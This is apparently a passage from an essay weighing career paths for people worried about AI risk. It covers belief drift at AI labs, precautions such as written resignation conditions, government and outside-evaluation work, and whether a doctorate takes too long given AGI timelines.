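Independent organisations can lose credibility when people move between them and the companies. In September 2026, Sacks accused METR of being "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" and said the companies should stop pretending that it was independent. Sacks has political reasons to attack proposals for regulation, and his accusation isn't evidence that any METR result is wrong, but it does show a drawback of having so many worried people in a small circle of employers. Another drawback, as Carlsmith acknowledges, is that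 if Anthropic hires too much of the safety community's talent, people may think alike and become less willing to criticise the company. He decided to accept making this problem slightly worse.

### Pay, colleagues and belief drift

People who join the field may also find that their surroundings change their beliefs for reasons they would not endorse. Colleagues and money can shape beliefs in any workplace, but no published study has followed new laboratory staff to measure how large this effect is. 80,000 Hours thinks a worried person is unlikely to reverse their views completely, because the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously. Several people it consulted still gave the possibility of such changes in belief as a reason to stay out.

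Contact with AI safety professionals can change people's views quickly. In *Are we cooked?* (edwardf8, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon student records how their views changed at a three-day workshop run by AI safety groups at MIT and Harvard in March 2026. On the flight there, the student was "very anti-company". By the end of the first day, working at OpenAI seemed acceptable to them if done with good intentions. On the second day, a Redwood Research researcher advised being critical of companies but not of the people in them. At the end, the student still wanted strict regulation and an academic career.

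The student had heard real arguments, including that AI might soon automate research, and may have found them convincing. The student had also slept very little and spent nearly 48 hours discussing AI safety with people who mostly shared a view of it. Even the student could not be sure whether the arguments or the circumstances mattered more.

Financial incentives are harder to avoid than the influence of colleagues. Laboratories pay partly in shares, which employees usually receive only if they stay for some years, and some people find it difficult to leave when they think they should. One reader told Carlsmith that people whose judgement might lead a company to delay a model should not lose a fortune if the model is delayed. An Anthropic employee replied that shares had almost no effect on their decisions compared with friends, status and the pleasure of being in the know. Another reader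 pointed out that people can't reliably notice what influences them. Both may be right, in which case giving up the shares would remove only part of the problem.

Carlsmith kept his shares for now. He said he cared about what he could donate, but acknowledged that he also cared about his own security and helping his family. He said he might give the shares up later.

Drift can also make people more worried. In 2026, new lab staff joined companies where over a thousand people had just signed a public warning. They might become more afraid of AI because they see better evidence, or because their colleagues are afraid. Someone who joins to slow AI down could also come to think, for good reasons, that alignment is going well. Carlsmith therefore refused to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' views.

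### Precautions against drift

80,000 Hours recommends that employees of AI companies spend time with people outside the company who care about the risks, and have some friends whose income doesn't depend on the company's success. It also advises them to keep enough savings to leave and to watch for changes in their role. It has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other work.

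Carlsmith took several such steps. He had already published his main views on AI, so he and others can compare them with what he says later. Before joining Anthropic, he agreed with the company that he could write freely about AI in general and would need permission only to write about his work there. If in practice he could no longer write as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

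Neither cites evidence that these precautions work. Most are sensible and take little effort, and savings make it easier to resign, whatever the employee believes. Outside friends are less certain to help, because if they all come from the AI safety community, they may keep an employee worried whether or not the evidence still justifies it. A friend who thinks the danger is exaggerated would also be useful.

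If people write down in advance when they would leave, their excuses for staying could be easier to spot, but the conditions must be precise. Maria might write that she will resign "if the company becomes reckless", and then find each new decision just about acceptable. A better condition would be that she will resign if the company releases a model against its safety team's advice, or takes away the team's promised computing power. She could give a copy to two friends outside the company and ask them to check it every six months. She would then have to explain any change to someone who doesn't work there.

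Precise conditions are hard to write for the most important decisions. Karnofsky, speaking for himself, has said he would not choose a fixed capability level at which a company should stop. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed clear signs of wanting to, he would want no part in building it. In less clear cases, he would ask whether stopping would persuade governments and competitors to act, or whether they would laugh and carry on. An employee could use such a test to justify almost any decision.

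Companies have the same difficulty with their own promises. OpenAI had pledged that if a model reached the critical level of risk, it would pause development until it could build better controls. When GPT-6 Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI paused a good deal of work and said many tasks would stay paused until they met its new security standard. It released the model less than four weeks after announcing the delay. Whether it kept its promise depends on whether the new controls were good enough, which OpenAI judged for itself.

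Researchers could test written conditions fairly easily. They could ask a random half of a group of new employees to write some and share them with a friend, then compare how the two halves' beliefs and careers developed. It would be harder to decide which changes counted as drift and which as learning.

### Government, outside evaluation and campaigning

People can work on AI risk without joining a lab. Government probably had the most direct effect on the companies in summer 2026. Nolan reports that export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. No group of employees has clearly achieved as much. Technical staff in government may also be harder to replace than lab engineers, because government pays less and struggles more to recruit. But officials depend on the politicians above them,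 and after the September calls for a slowdown, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Outside evaluators can publish results that a company might prefer to keep quiet, if the company gives them access. Amodei's and Altman's promises should create more of this work, and White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett welcomed the idea. Since Sacks has already questioned METR's independence, evaluators who have no shares in a lab or close ties to its staff will be especially useful. A few years at Anthropic or OpenAI might therefore make someone who wants to do this work later seem less independent.

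Campaigning and policy work need less technical knowledge and little access to models. The student from Carnegie Mellon thought that anyone who really expected AI to end the world in three or four years should be trying to convince the public instead of doing research, and was surprised that many researchers agreed. Some seemed to think regulation was unrealistic. But plenty of policy work is unfinished. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published a week after the employee letter, contains tentative proposals that nobody needed a laboratory job to write. Campaigners may also face pressure to agree with their group, though, and may ask for things that turn out to be harmful.

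Researchers at universities have less computing power than those at AI companies but more freedom to criticise the companies. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher, listed influence on the future, resources and money among the reasons academics move to industry. In his August 2025 talk, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, he told those who stay to do something that is possible only in a university. For a worried researcher, this could mean studying a question that no company wants answered, or checking a company's safety claims without needing its permission to publish.

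### Whether a doctorate takes too long

In a talk, Sohl-Dickstein mocked a student who expected AGI in three years but planned to spend two finishing a doctorate, then do a postdoc and apply for faculty jobs. According to the talk, people in San Francisco's AI laboratories mostly expected AGI in two to five years, so someone who started a five-year doctorate to prepare for AGI could finish after it arrived.

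How much this matters depends on the whole of a person's forecast and on how much the doctorate helps. Suppose it takes five years, during which the student does nothing useful for safety, and that work done after AGI arrives counts for nothing. The student could otherwise start a safety job straight away. With a forecast shaped like Maria's, the doctorate is worth doing only if it makes the student this much more useful in each later year:

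| Median time until AGI | Chance that AGI arrives during the doctorate | Increase in usefulness needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 77% | 6.8 times |
| 5 years | 50% | 2.9 times |
| 10 years (Maria's timeline) | 20% | 1.6 times |
| 20 years | 7% | 1.3 times |

A doctorate could plausibly make someone 1.6 times as useful, especially if research jobs require one, but a sevenfold increase would be very surprising. The table undervalues doctorates by leaving out what students who work on safety can contribute before graduating. But it also leaves out the chance that AI will automate much of what students learn well before AGI arrives, which would make a doctorate less useful.

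Short timelines have also been a poor guide before. In about 2017, some worried people were already asking whether a doctorate would take too long. A student who started one that year would normally have finished by 2023, in time for the period when AI safety grew fastest. The evidence for short timelines is much stronger today, but someone who gives up a doctorate because of it should have a definite job to take instead.

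People also warn prospective students that AI progress could stall. When a software developer left a comfortable job in 2026 to join Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and study how people work with AI, a friend told him that he was ten years late and might graduate just in time for another AI winter. In *Why a PhD in AI Now?* (maxsolomonhenry, 2026), he agreed that the industry was overhyped. He went anyway because he expected people to keep using AI that plans and acts, and he wanted to help them stay in control of their own work, a reason that would hold across a wide range of AGI timelines.

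David Bau, a professor who studies the inner workings of neural networks, gave the Carnegie Mellon student advice that doesn't depend on AGI timelines. He said people should treat a doctorate as something they do only once, and start one only when they have an idea they badly need to teach others. The student decided to consider working in industry or at a non-profit first.
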